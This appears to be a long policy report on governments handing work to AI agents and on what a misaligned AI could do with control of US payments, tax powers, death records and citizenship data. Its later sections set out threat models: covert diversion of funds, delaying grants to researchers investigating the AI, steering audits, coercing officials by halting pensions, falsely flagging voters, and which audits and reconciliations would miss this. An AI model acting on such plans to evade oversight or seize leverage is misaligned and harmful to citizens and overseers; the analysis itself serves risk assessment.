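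Keeping agents on government infrastructure should make it easier for the UAE to shut them down. But when agencies share tools through FedAI, a flaw in one tool could affect all the agencies that use it, which is also a risk of shared purchasing in the United States.

Mira, an AI assistant for government services, will be available to the public from March 2027. Abu Dhabi is also working with OpenAI to make its government's rules readable by AI. The state oil company, ADNOC, may have gone further than the ministries. Its chief executive said in May that it already ran more than 115 AI agents in areas such as finance, procurement and auditing, but he did not say how much they could do without approval.

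By the end of November, the federal government had four agents, a strategy, a platform and a list of partners, but it had not said what share of its work the agents had taken over. The target could still prompt a very rapid expansion in 2027, especially if ministers believe their jobs depend on meeting it.

### Albania: an AI minister

Albania has given an AI system a more senior title than any other country in this section, but apparently very little power. Diella started as a chatbot in January 2025. According to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026), the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama made it minister for public procurement, presenting it as a way to fight corruption in government contracts.

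According to Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026), on paper, Diella's duties included evaluating procurement across the country and deciding who wins public contracts. An AI system that really did this would rank high on most of the five tests, because it would affect a great deal of money and because judging bids leaves more room for discretion than working out a tenant's rent support.

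However, there is no public sign that Diella has decided any tender. Rama has said that it will eventually help monitor purchases and evaluate bids, but the government had not fully explained how by August 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Economy Minister Delina Ibrahimaj said in an undated Media and Information Agency announcement, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, that she aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, so it was evidently not yet in use there.

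In its most recent public role, on 17 November 2026, Diella presented a new model for centralized purchasing, which the government promotes as less bureaucratic and more transparent, according to Kalemi's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reported that Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, which would join Diella in the new system.

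Prosecutors are investigating AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. They placed the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest, according to the Tirana Times. IntelliNews, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported in August that prosecutors had charged both of them, along with two owners of technology companies, but had not indicted anyone. The case includes orders to seize more than 40 million euros in assets. The tenders in question do not include Diella's development.

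The allegations concern the people who control Diella rather than how it works. Koha reports that AKSHI runs much of the state's digital infrastructure, including Diella. According to Verfassungsblog, the prime minister's office and agencies such as AKSHI supervise the system, and no parliamentary committee is responsible for it. The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable. If Diella starts to judge bids, the value of that promise will depend on whether someone outside these bodies can audit its decisions.

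### Ukraine, the United Kingdom and Australia

Ukraine's ambitions are close to Estonia's, and Ilves has helped with Ukraine's digital government programme. Mykhailo Fedorov, then first deputy prime minister, wrote in the Agentic State group's white paper that AI should be the foundation of public administration. He wanted people to get from a need to a result with "just one request or a single voice message". This is a goal, and it leaves open whether an official would approve the result.

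*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) reports that some authorities in the United Kingdom use AI tools to analyze the sentiment of large numbers of public comments, for example in consultations on local development plans. The tools advise planners, but in practice they may also determine which objections planners notice.

In September 2026 senior officials from Australia's tax office and from Services Australia, which pays benefits, said they expected citizens' AI agents to deal with the government's agents one day. But Jonathon Thorpe, the deputy chief executive of Services Australia, said that "we don't have the plumbing necessary for agentic identity", according to Information Age's *Can you do my tax?* (2026). He also asked who would be responsible if a citizen set up an agent badly. For now he sees agents helping his staff explain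 payments and obligations to the public. Estonia is trying to build the identity infrastructure that Thorpe says is missing.

### Pressure from citizens' own AI tools

Governments may also have to automate because people already use AI to write their requests. A good appeal or complaint used to take time and some expertise to write, but a chatbot can now draft one in seconds. Schmitz and colleagues use the term "agentic flooding" for an AI-enabled surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a public service.

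One study used language models, with human checks, to search for such surges in demand for government services in 12 countries. The search produced 2,288 candidate services. A case counted if there was a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable source that attributed the change to AI. Only 84 cases, in 11 jurisdictions, met all three conditions, and in 58 of them government officials attributed the change to AI.

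In 87% of the cases, people used language models to write sophisticated text and handled the rest of the process by hand. Schmitz and colleagues did not yet see agents navigating government websites on their own. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, and some cases showed both. Some German social courts had 55% more cases in 2025 than the year before and largely attributed the rise to AI. Some letters in German cases ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people used AI-generated medical certificates to try to obtain disability benefits.

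The study cannot show how much of the extra demand AI caused. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and other things affect how many people apply for benefits or go to court. But the study probably missed cases, because it required a public statement about AI.

American courts offer more detailed evidence of the same trend. *The New Pro Se* (2026) reports that the share of plaintiffs in federal civil cases without a lawyer rose from 11.33% to 16.94% after generative AI tools became available. Complaints that showed signs of AI drafting cited more law, but judges were more likely to dismiss them. So courts may have to do more work without many more people winning.

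In 14 of the 84 cases, governments made it harder to apply, for instance by limiting access. Japan blocked some submissions to a consultation on energy policy by IP address, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. In 13 cases governments made small changes to the service, and in 21 they introduced their own AI tools, nearly always to handle a single step.

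Schmitz and colleagues do not think flooding severely threatens government operations, because fees and limits can usually stop it. But these measures hurt poor and vulnerable people most, and many countries ban fees for welfare applications. Hiring more staff costs money, and redesigning a service can take years. This makes AI processing tempting, although the law in many places restricts automated decisions.

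A government that rushes to automate while its backlog grows is likely to check its AI less carefully. The same company's model could also end up both writing claims and assessing them. If that model were misaligned, it could write claims that it would later approve. None of the 84 cases involved anything like this, and it would require much more delegation than any of these governments has described.

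### What governments have handed over by December 2026

| Country | Function | Degree of delegation | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Answering questions about public services (Bürokratt) | Advises | In use in 2026 |
| Estonia | Agents acting for citizens and businesses (AI ID codes, Aruait) | None yet; planned permissions to read or act, with a person's signature where required | Identity plan June 2026; Aruait May 2026 to April 2028 |
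| UAE | Procurement, tax audit and customer service | Advises or assists staff | Launched May 2026 |
| UAE | Technical support | Assists staff; unclear how far it acts alone | Launched May 2026 |
| UAE | Half of government sectors, services and operations | Target only; April announcement described acting without approval | Announced April 2026, due April 2028 |
| Albania | Public procurement (Diella) | No known authority over tenders | Chatbot January 2025; minister September 2025 |
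| Ukraine | Public services on request | Goal only; role of officials unclear | Stated October 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Analyzing public comments, including on local plans | Advises | Reported 2026 |
| Australia | Tax and benefits services | Officials favor AI that assists staff; not ready to deal with citizens' agents | Stated September 2026 |

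## What could be done with control of public payments and taxes?

The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, part of the US Treasury Department, made nearly 1.3 billion payments worth over $6 trillion in fiscal year 2025, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026). That was more than 88% of all federal payments.

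The audits and court papers about the Bureau describe ordinary software run by people, so AI control of it is hypothetical. They do show what a newcomer can and can't do there, because a small team of political appointees gained access to its systems in early 2025, while the administration was trying to stop foreign aid.

### From a government decision to a bank account

The Department of Veterans Affairs decides whether a veteran qualifies for a monthly disability payment and how much she should get. Its staff then put her payment into a file with many others and send it to the Bureau. An AI that did this work could refuse her, change the amount or leave her out of the file, and nobody later in the chain would look at her medical evidence again.

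The file first waits in a holding area, according to a federal court affidavit by the career official who runs the Bureau's payment operations (Robinson, 2025, *Affidavit of Vona Robinson*). The Bureau checks the file for errors and compares the payees with lists of people who have died, owe the government money or are barred from doing business with it. It reports any matches to the agency, which decides how to respond. An AI running these checks could not refuse a payment, but it could flag a valid one or miss an improper one.

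The agency then certifies the payments. A data entry operator prepares a batch and a certifying officer approves it. The certifying officer is responsible for the legality of the payment, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *“DOGE” Access to Treasury Payment Systems Raises Serious Risks*. An AI in that officer's place would decide what the government pays. If the same model also prepared the batches, the approval might no longer be an independent check.

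The government isn't always careful about who it gives authority over payments. The inspector general tested 66 forms that gave officials that authority and found that the Bureau had accepted 31 that were incomplete. Some did not show that the official had finished the required training.

The Bureau must make any payment that an agency has certified. Its staff check that each batch is in the right format, has been certified and adds up correctly, but not whether the recipient is entitled to the money. They may withhold part of a payment to cover a debt, but otherwise the law gives the Bureau almost no discretion. Anyone who controlled its computers, however, could delay or stop payments for hundreds of agencies.

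Finally, the Bureau sends payment files to the Federal Reserve, the central bank, mostly for electronic transfer (GAO, *Department of Government Efficiency*, 2026). The veteran's bank then credits her account. An AI at her bank could hold up the money but could not decide who was entitled to it.

Some money is paid out in other ways. Many grant recipients draw on accounts that an agency has approved in advance, and some agencies issue their own payments.

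### From a tax return to a seized bank account

Most Americans calculate their own income tax and report it on a return. The IRS then records the amount as a debt, a step called assessment. If the IRS thinks someone owes more, it must usually send a notice and give them 90 days to petition the Tax Court before it can collect the extra money. An AI that assessed tax could propose a wrong bill, but a taxpayer who petitioned in time could have a judge review it before the IRS collected.

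Refunds go through the same payment chain as the veteran's benefit. The IRS approves the refund and the Bureau pays it. An AI at the IRS could hold a refund for review, and the taxpayer would struggle to tell a malicious delay from an ordinary fraud check.

Choosing whom to audit involves more discretion. IRS models already score returns, although officials make the final choice. If an AI made that choice, it could let a company permanently avoid tax it owes by not selecting it for audit, because the IRS normally has only three years to assess more tax on a return.

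The IRS and other agencies can collect debts from money the government is about to pay out. Under the Treasury Offset Program, the Bureau of the Fiscal Service checks payees' names and taxpayer numbers against a database of debtors and withholds what the law allows. An AI that ran the program could redirect part of a person's benefits or tax refund without any new decision by the paying agency.

The program also has a long-standing gap. The system for international payments has never compared its payees with the debtor database since it started in 2004, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General. The Bureau checked payments abroad by three agencies over about two months and found more than 13,000, worth over $18 million, that went to people with recorded debts. (Not all of those payments were eligible for withholding.)

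The strongest tax power is the levy, which lets the IRS take wages or money in a bank account without suing first. The IRS generally has to give 30 days' notice, during which the taxpayer can ask for a hearing, and after a levy a bank holds the money for 21 days before handing it over. But because employers and banks must obey a valid levy, an AI that issued levies could do serious damage to a household or a small business.

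### The fight over the Treasury's payment system

On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in foreign development aid and ordered every agency to set up a DOGE team. The Treasury's team had two members. Marko Elez, an engineer who had worked for Elon Musk's companies, started on January 21. Thomas Krause, the chief executive of a software company, started on January 23 and kept his company job.

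Four days after the inauguration, Elon Musk's allies asked the Treasury to immediately suspend payments by USAID, the foreign aid agency. David Lebryk, the department's top career official, replied that he did not believe it had the "legal authority to stop an authorized payment certified by an agency", according to Raw Story's *Emails reveal new details about Elon Musk allies*, which summarizes reporting by CNN. He suggested involving the State Department, which oversaw USAID, as a less risky option.

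The Treasury's leaders then approved a plan for the Bureau to pick out USAID's payment files before certification. On January 27, before any of the files had reached the Bureau, the State Department decided to intercept them itself. By January 31, Lebryk was leaving after more than three decades of service. Fortune (2025) reported that he retired when the new team asked to see sensitive data.

That day the Bureau received orders to flag payments from four other accounts. One belonged to the Millennium Challenge Corporation, another aid agency, and three paid for refugee programs at the health department. The Bureau would hold the payment files and send copies to the State Department for a quick review. Its staff first searched for the files by hand, and Elez later helped automate the search.

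The process caught very little. On February 7 it flagged four files of refugee payments, which went ahead the same day after the State Department decided it had no authority over them. On February 10 it flagged one Millennium Challenge Corporation payment, which the corporation's own certifying official withdrew. Robinson swore that, to the best of her knowledge, the DOGE team's work had not prevented the Bureau from making any certified payment.

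Elez resigned on February 6. A week later Krause took over the duties of the fiscal assistant secretary, who oversees the Bureau. Career civil servants had held that post for decades.

#### What the courts did

Nineteen states sued on February 7. The next day a federal judge in New York barred political appointees from Treasury systems that held personal or financial data about payees, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*.

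On February 21, Judge Jeannette Vargas granted a longer-lasting order against the DOGE team. Her opinion in *State of New York v. Trump* (Vargas, 2025) explained that the harm the states had shown was the threatened disclosure of their bank details. She therefore protected that data but refused to stop the team from developing automated ways to halt payments, which left open who could interfere with them.

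Vargas allowed one new team member access on April 11, after the Treasury showed that he had been properly trained and vetted. In May she allowed others access on similar terms. The government appealed, and the modified order was still in force in late November 2025.

A retirees' group and other plaintiffs lost a similar case in Washington. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly refused them an injunction in March 2025 and issued a final judgment for the Treasury on March 5, 2026 (*Alliance for Retired Americans v. Bessent*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026).

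Meanwhile, the administration had frozen far more money by working through the aid agencies. An agency can stop a payment by declining to certify it, which leaves the Bureau with nothing to pay. In March 2025 the Supreme Court left in place a judge's order to pay nearly $2 billion for foreign aid work that contractors and charities had already done, according to SCOTUSblog. ABC News' *USAID official says 'changes' to system have delayed payments to some staffers* (2025) reported that a USAID official admitted in a sworn statement that "changes" to the agency's payment system had left some of its own staff without allowances.

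#### What the team could really do

GAO does not name the two team members, but the dates it gives match those of Elez and Krause. It found that Elez could view, copy and print data in three systems. He could also read copies of the source code for the main payment system, the certification system and the system that grant recipients use to draw funds.

A Bureau administrator also mistakenly gave Elez the power to modify data in the certification system, including payment amounts, after the request for his access had been changed several times. According to GAO, he had this power from January 31 to February 1 but did not log in until February 5, and GAO found no sign that he changed any data.

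The Bureau first gave a different account of the mistake. In *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli*, Gioeli (2025), then a deputy commissioner at the Bureau, told the court that staff had discovered the error on February 6, after Elez had used the system under supervision. He was relying on a preliminary review, whereas GAO's dates come from the account logs. Still, the Bureau couldn't immediately say when an outsider had been able to alter federal payments.

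GAO also found that Elez had emailed a file with the names and payment amounts of more than 350 people to DOGE staff at another agency without permission. The password was in the same email. The Bureau's filter did not stop the email, and staff found it only after he had left.

Krause had no account of his own, but he could ask staff to open any payment system and show him what he wanted. His viewing wasn't logged under his name, so the Bureau can't list what he saw.

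Several stronger claims remain unproven. Press reports in February 2025 said that Elez could rewrite the code of the live systems, but Gioeli swore that he could only change copies in a separate environment. Musk boasted that DOGE was "rapidly shutting down" payments to a Lutheran charity, but nobody had confirmed it at the time. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Treasury Update* alleged that Elez was creating new and perhaps less visible ways to block payments. The process for flagging aid payments partly fits this description, but the payment records that Robinson described do not show a hidden process.

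Democratic senators Warren and Wyden (2026) wrote in July that one DOGE employee had improper access for "over a year". Elez had access for about ten days, according to GAO's dates. GAO is still examining what DOGE staff did after April 11, 2025.

### Why payment systems give people power

*Elon Musk Weaponizes the Government* (Farrell and Newman, 2025) compares the Treasury's system with SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. After September 11, 2001, American officials demanded access to SWIFT's data, which helped them see who was paying whom. A decade later, the United States used SWIFT and its own control over dollar payments to cut Iran off from the global financial system.

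Farrell and Newman argue that a central payment system gives its controller the power to see where money goes and to block it. They thought the Bureau's systems offered both powers. If political leaders could stop payments at will, anyone who relied on federal money would come to depend on those leaders' favor.

An AI that controlled public payments might gain leverage without blocking any of them. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposed DOGE's access to payment systems, pointed out that the perceived ability to stop payments could be enough to pressure people into concessions. For example, a university that fears for its grants may drop a project without being threatened.

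But Farrell and Newman doubted that DOGE could do this soon. It had few people, and they knew little about how government works. The government's old, tangled software might also protect it by accident, because it is so hard to repurpose. Farrell and Newman expected accidental damage before any efficient coercion, and noted that the United States had taken decades to turn the world's financial networks into weapons.

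Events since then support much of their caution. The team gained a wide view of payments within two weeks, but the Bureau used it only to flag a handful of files and left the decisions to other officials.

### Would an AI do better than the DOGE team?

The team got access because the Treasury secretary approved its work. Career staff set up safeguards, but they didn't have the authority to keep the team out, and the official who objected left. Public servants may likewise give an AI system broad access because their leaders have told them to.

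The Bureau's lapses were ordinary office mistakes. For example, officials assumed that Elez had signed the security rules because he had a Bureau laptop. GAO warned that the same weaknesses could lead to serious incidents involving other people with broad access, such as system administrators. If AI agents maintained these systems, they would routinely have that kind of access.

We can otherwise learn little about AI from the episode. Elez worked at the Treasury for 16 days, and by the end reporters and state attorneys general were watching closely. What held the team back might not hold back an AI. A government could run thousands of copies of a model, and a capable model could read old code far faster than a new employee. The IRS is already developing AI tools to explain and rewrite its old software.

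But an AI acting against its users would lack the team's greatest advantage, the backing of the president and the Treasury secretary. The Bureau removed Elez's access on the day he resigned. It could try to do the same to an AI it caught, as long as the Bureau still had other ways to make payments.

Anyone trying to stop the misuse of public payments would first have to detect it. The public learned about the Treasury dispute because people inside the department objected and talked about it. An office staffed mainly by AI would have fewer people who could do either.

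### Threats and quiet interference

An AI with control of payments could use it openly, for instance by stopping pensions or soldiers' pay until the government met its demands. The US Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service handles an average of about $200 billion a day, and many households could not manage for long without their payments. Five former Treasury secretaries, quoted by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, wrote in 2025 that even a hint of selectively suspending payments would be "a form of default".

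But if the AI made an open threat, the government would know exactly which system to shut down. The threat would give the AI lasting leverage only if officials could not quickly restore payments by other means. The Bureau's systems are also poorly suited to punishing one person, because they process payments in large batches and an attempt to single someone out could delay many other people's money.

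To avoid alerting anyone, a misaligned AI might quietly slow grants to a research group investigating it, steer auditors away from a company helping it, or divert small sums to buy computing power. This would work better from inside the agency that approves the grants or the tax office that chooses the audits, where delays and judgement calls are normal.

#### How large is 0.01%?

If an AI had diverted 0.01% of the money in the Bureau's main payment system in 2024, it would have taken $470 million. Farrell and Newman report that the system handled $4.7 trillion that year, which is consistent with Robinson's figure of $5.46 trillion a year for all the payments her office makes.

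The diverted $470 million would be a small fraction of the improper payments the government already makes. Agencies estimated these at $236 billion in fiscal year 2023, according to *Declaration of Thomas H. Krause* (Krause, 2025), and at about $162 billion in 2024. The diverted sum would equal about 0.2% of the 2023 estimate or 0.3% of the 2024 one.

These figures measure different things. The $4.7 trillion is everything one system paid out. The improper payment estimates cover selected programs across the government (more than 70 in 2023), including some that states run. They include underpayments as well as overpayments, and most improper payments are not fraud. The comparison shows only that a theft of this size would not stand out in the government's yearly totals.

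The theft might stand out in other ways. If the AI took the money by failing to pay 0.01% of the Bureau's payees, roughly 130,000 payments would go missing each year, and many of the unpaid people would call to complain. Inventing payees would avoid those complaints, but each one would need a certified payment and an account to receive it.

### What would catch it?

People whose payments don't arrive are probably the fastest check on the system. They know what they expected and when, and they can contact the agency, a member of Congress or a journalist. This check does not catch overpayments or audits that never happen.

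Officials can also look for tampering by comparing a payment's record in the certification system with its record in the main payment system. However, the Treasury Office of Inspector General found that the two systems use different lists of payment types, and 8 of the 77 payments it compared did not match. The Bureau did not consider the differences important, but routine mismatches make one caused by tampering harder to spot.

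Audits are slower and often rely on samples. The inspector general tested 77 of 56,030 batches from the main payment system. If one batch in 10,000 were corrupt, a sample that size would include a corrupt one less than 1% of the time. Searching all the records for anomalies works better for rare problems, and the same auditors used it to find six international batches that an agency had submitted twice, worth nearly $300,000 in all.

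Their report, like GAO's, came out more than a year after the payments and events it covered. That may be soon enough to discipline an employee or fix a form, but a misaligned AI could do a lot of harm in that time.

Banks can sometimes send money back. The agency that submitted the duplicates recovered all the money, but it took 38 days. In another case, criminals diverted more than $10 million in federal health grants to their own accounts. Banks rejected over $2 million of the deposits, and the government lost $7.8 million.

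All of these checks would be weaker in an agency that used one AI model to prepare payments, answer complaints and reconcile the accounts.

### The five tests

| Test | Agency that approves and certifies payments | Treasury's central payment system | IRS audits and collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One agency's programs, sometimes tens of millions of people | Nearly all federal payees | Nearly all taxpayers |
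| Discretion | Moderate, especially over evidence and timing | Almost none in law; great power to disrupt in practice | High over whom to audit, lower over the amount of tax |
| Visibility of misuse | High for missing payments, low for overpayments | High for a general stoppage, lower for small changes | High for a levy, very low for an audit that never happens |
| Reversibility | Back pay is possible, but the delay may already have done harm | Good if the money is still in the bank account | Poor once the time limit for assessing tax has passed |
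| Execution | The Treasury must pay what the agency certifies | The Federal Reserve and banks pass the money on without rechecking entitlement | Banks and employers must obey a valid levy |

On these tests, the central payment system has the widest reach but is the hardest to misuse without anyone noticing. Quiet interference would be easier at the certifying agency, because it has some discretion and the law requires the Treasury to carry out its decisions. Misuse of audit selection would leave the least evidence for a suspicious official to find, since the IRS keeps no audit file on a company it never examined. Even so, audit selection may look like the safest of these jobs to give to an AI, because it moves no money by itself.

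## What could be done with control of identity systems and official records?

Someone who controlled the lists of dead people that the US Treasury checks before making payments could disrupt a pension without touching the payment system. Much of government depends on registers like these, which are official records that other bodies treat as correct, such as those of population, land or companies.

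As with payments, AI control of these registers is hypothetical. But updating and comparing records is tedious work on a huge scale, so it is an obvious job to give to AI agents.

### Records that describe and records that decide

Some government records only describe a fact, such as whether a person is alive. A pensioner falsely recorded as dead still has a legal right to her pension, and she can get her payments back by proving that she is alive.

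Some official records create a legal status. In England and Wales, under the Land Registration Act 2002, the person registered as the owner of a house legally owns it, even if the transfer was forged. The previous owner can ask the Land Registry or a court to correct the register, and may get compensation, but the registered person remains the legal owner until the register is corrected.

A digital identity certificate also creates a status. It is an electronic record that links a person to the secret key on her identity card, which she uses to log in and sign documents. If the issuer suspends the certificate, she can do neither, and proving who she is is not enough to restore it.

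A British company makes someone a director by appointing them, and the public register at Companies House only records the appointment. But banks and customers use the register to find out who can act for the company, so a false entry could help an impostor.

For an AI seeking leverage, the legal distinction might matter less than how many others rely on the record. For example, a living person who is recorded as dead still has a right to her pension, but that right is not much use while every office and bank treats her as dead.

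### A living man in the death records

The US Social Security Administration's Numident file covers everyone who has ever had a Social Security number and includes dates of death. The agency learns of deaths mainly from the states, but also from relatives, funeral homes, banks and other federal agencies, according to its *Social Security Provides Update about its Death Record* (2025). Auditors found in 2008 that the agency treated reports from relatives and funeral homes as verified and posted them immediately.

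The Numident then automatically exports each death to a second file, the Death Master File, says Jeremiah Schofield, a former senior official at the Social Security Administration. Senators Blumenthal and Warren (2026) published his account in June. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Death Data*, the agency shares death data with federal and state agencies and sends a limited extract to the Commerce Department, which distributes it to authorized users. These users include banks and credit bureaus (Social Security Advisory Board, *Board Recommends Shifting Death Data Collection to Treasury*, 2019).

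KUOW's *How do you convince Social Security you're alive* describes how Leonard "Ned" Johnson of Seattle learned in February 2025 that he had been wrongly recorded as dead. His bank sent his wife a letter of condolence, which said that more than $5,000 of his Social Security benefits had gone back to the government from their joint account. A few days later, an insurer wrote that it had canceled their Medicare cover. Johnson said that being recorded as dead also wipes out a person's credit record.

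A false death entry can also cause a working-age person to lose a job. The Social Security Advisory Board lists denial of employment among the possible consequences, and Schofield says that a person marked as dead cannot legally work.

Correcting the entry took Johnson much longer than it had taken the entry to spread. His local Social Security office first offered him an appointment on March 13, then moved it to March 24. He went on March 13 anyway and waited eight hours before an official agreed to remove the entry. When he returned later that month, the agency's records still showed him as dead. Nobody could produce the form that had led to the entry. The bank had returned the couple's money, but Social Security had taken the same amount again.

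The official procedure for correcting a false death record puts much of the work on the victim. People must show original documents, and the agency then offers them a letter to give to banks, doctors and others, according to the Social Security Administration's *What should I do if I am incorrectly listed as deceased*. Staff can also ask for a person's consent to notify other organizations, according to the agency's *Language Exhibits for Erroneous Death Cases* (2023). But one man told News 12 Long Island that the agency had been quick to tell others he was dead and then simply gave him a letter. Organizations may therefore learn of a correction one at a time, even though the false entry can reach dozens of them automatically.

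### How many entries are wrong?

The Social Security Administration recorded 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and found that 12,504 of them (0.22%) were wrong, according to its Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026).

That percentage probably makes 2025 look better than it was. The agency usually receives a little over three million death reports a year, but in 2025 it was also adding death dates in bulk to the records of people who would have been older than 115. Those additions raised the total without adding many mistakes. The number of wrong entries is a better guide. In 2019 the Social Security Advisory Board put it at about 8,000 a year.

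The inspector general also checked how staff had corrected wrong death entries for 175 beneficiaries between 2020 and 2024. In 78 cases (45%), staff had not properly documented why the agency had recorded the death or why they had removed it. In two cases, they had not updated the payment record to restore benefits. The inspector general concluded that the agency could not identify the causes of its errors or spot trends in them.

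If an AI marked a few dozen living people as dead each year, their cases would be mixed in with thousands of accidental errors, many of which have no recorded cause.

### The entries against living immigrants

In April 2025 the Social Security Administration recorded 6,231 living immigrants as dead, as its inspector general confirmed in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden (SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025)). Leland Dudek, then the acting commissioner, ordered the change. The Department of Homeland Security had supplied the names and said these people's parole, a temporary permission to be in the country, had ended.

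Sources told CBS News that the Social Security Administration had given some immigrants false dates of death and renamed its death file the "ineligible master file". Within days, nearly three dozen of the immigrants had gone to Social Security offices and proved they were alive, according to press reports collected in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead*.

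The agency removed the death entries in early June. Later that month it marked the same people's records to show that they had no current immigration status. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites a New York Times report that banks checking these people's numbers would see them as "unverified".

Schofield's account goes beyond what the agency has confirmed. He says his office refused to make the entries because it had no evidence of any deaths, and that the agency's lawyers advised that the request was illegal. The entries went ahead anyway. He also says that Homeland Security later sent a list of 2.7 million more people to mark as dead. According to Schofield, Jon Koval, a member of the DOGE team, said the people on the list would either leave the country because their lives had been ruined or go to a Social Security office, where staff would send them to be detained.

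Schofield says that, as far as he knew, the agency had not marked those 2.7 million people as dead when he retired in October 2025. FedScoop's *SSA hasn't marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* (2026) reports that Frank Bisignano, the current commissioner, told Congress in June 2026 that the agency had not added living people to the file since he arrived and had no plans to. A congressman had asked whether it had done so "knowingly", so Bisignano's answer is compatible with the thousands of accidental entries. The agency made the April 2025 entries before he arrived.

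No court appears to have decided whether the death entries were legal. Unions and a retirees' group that were already suing over DOGE's access to Social Security data raised the entries in April 2025, in Democracy Forward's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Expand Hearing Scope* (2025). The judge restricted DOGE's access that month, but the Supreme Court suspended her order in June 2025 and an appeals court threw it out in April 2026. The case continues, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, AFL-CIO v. Social Security* records no ruling on the entries.

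Officials changed one field in a file and could expect banks to freeze accounts and employers to dismiss people without being ordered to. An AI with permission to edit that field would be in the same position, though without the officials' political backing.

### Citizenship records and voter rolls

The agency has since changed records on a much larger scale. It has added 17 million dates of death since January 2025 and filled in missing citizenship information on about 25 million records, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026). It is also changing the citizenship status on another 8.5 million.

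According to Schofield, staff adding the early batches of death dates screened the records for people who might still be alive, then ran them overnight in groups of hundreds of thousands. They had planned to wait two to four weeks after a test run in case anyone reported losing benefits, but Dudek told them not to. An AI agent could do this job quickly, and telling it to skip the pause would be just as easy.

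The new citizenship information came from SAVE, a Homeland Security system about 40 years old that officials originally used to check whether noncitizens qualified for public benefits. In May 2025 the Trump administration added people born as US citizens to SAVE, connected it to Social Security records, and let states check many people at once, as Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). States then began checking their voter rolls against SAVE.

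SAVE now relies partly on Social Security's records, while Social Security fills gaps in its records from SAVE. An official who sees the same citizenship status in both might think two sources agree when one entry was copied from the other. If an AI falsified an entry in one system, the false entry might be copied into the other without the AI having to change both.

By September 2026 the expanded system had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 of them (about 0.04%) as potential noncitizens, according to government figures in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Some of the people flagged were citizens, and states canceled the registrations of some of them. An examination of the system found that 22% of the people it flagged were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen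 voters* (2026). If that rate held for all 28,635, the system would have wrongly flagged about 6,300 citizens.

Sooknanan ruled in June 2026 that the expansion was illegal, and found that the agencies had combined private data they knew to be unreliable. In September the Supreme Court let the government use the system again for now. The majority wrote that her order had stopped the government from making individual checks that the law allows before an election. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, said the majority had ignored the harm to voters, such as recently naturalized citizens whose registrations states might cancel.

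An AI that maintained citizenship records could wrongly flag eligible voters as noncitizens in a few places where it wanted a particular result. Several thousand false flags would be hard to notice among hundreds of millions of records, but could affect the result of a very close local or state race. The AI could also damage trust in an election by flagging many people, even if no state removed them from its voter rolls.

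Some safeguards make it harder to remove eligible voters from the rolls. States decide whether to remove a voter, and federal law bars them from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, which gives people time to object. The administration argues that this ban does not protect noncitizens who registered improperly. A wrongly flagged citizen can also prove her citizenship if she learns of the problem in time.

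People are already interested in using the records this way. In January 2026, the government told a court that a member of the DOGE team at Social Security had agreed to help an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results. The plan was to match Social Security data to voter rolls, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The government found no evidence that the employee had given the group any data.

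American law used to rely on keeping government records separate. Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974 partly because of public anger over a proposed national data center, and in 1988 it required agencies to sign a written agreement before matching their files. Separate files are inconvenient for officials, but they limit how far a false entry can spread.

### When the identity check itself fails

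Estonians use their identity cards to log in to websites and sign documents. In August 2017 researchers told the Estonian authorities about a flaw in the chips of about 800,000 cards. Someone with enough computing power could in theory have worked out a card's secret key and impersonated its owner, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017).

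The authorities released a software fix on October 25 and began updating cards on October 31, with technical problems at first. On November 3 the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. Until owners renewed the certificates, they could still use the cards as physical identity documents but not to access their internet bank or other online services, according to LHV's notice to its bank customers, *Important information for ID-card users* (2017).

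By early December, owners had renewed about 330,000 cards. By the end of March 2018 they had renewed 494,000, or 95% of the cards that people used electronically. The government then permanently revoked the certificates of nearly 300,000 other cards, most of which had not been used online for a year. *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (Estonian Information System Authority, 2018) gives these final figures and reports that the authorities knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaw.

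Estonia took about two months to suspend the ID cards after learning of the flaw, and another five to finish renewing them. It was well prepared, because people could renew their certificates from home and the chips contained other cryptographic software that the update could use instead. But close to 5,000 public and private services relied on the card, and most could no longer go back to face-to-face checks and handwritten signatures, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018).

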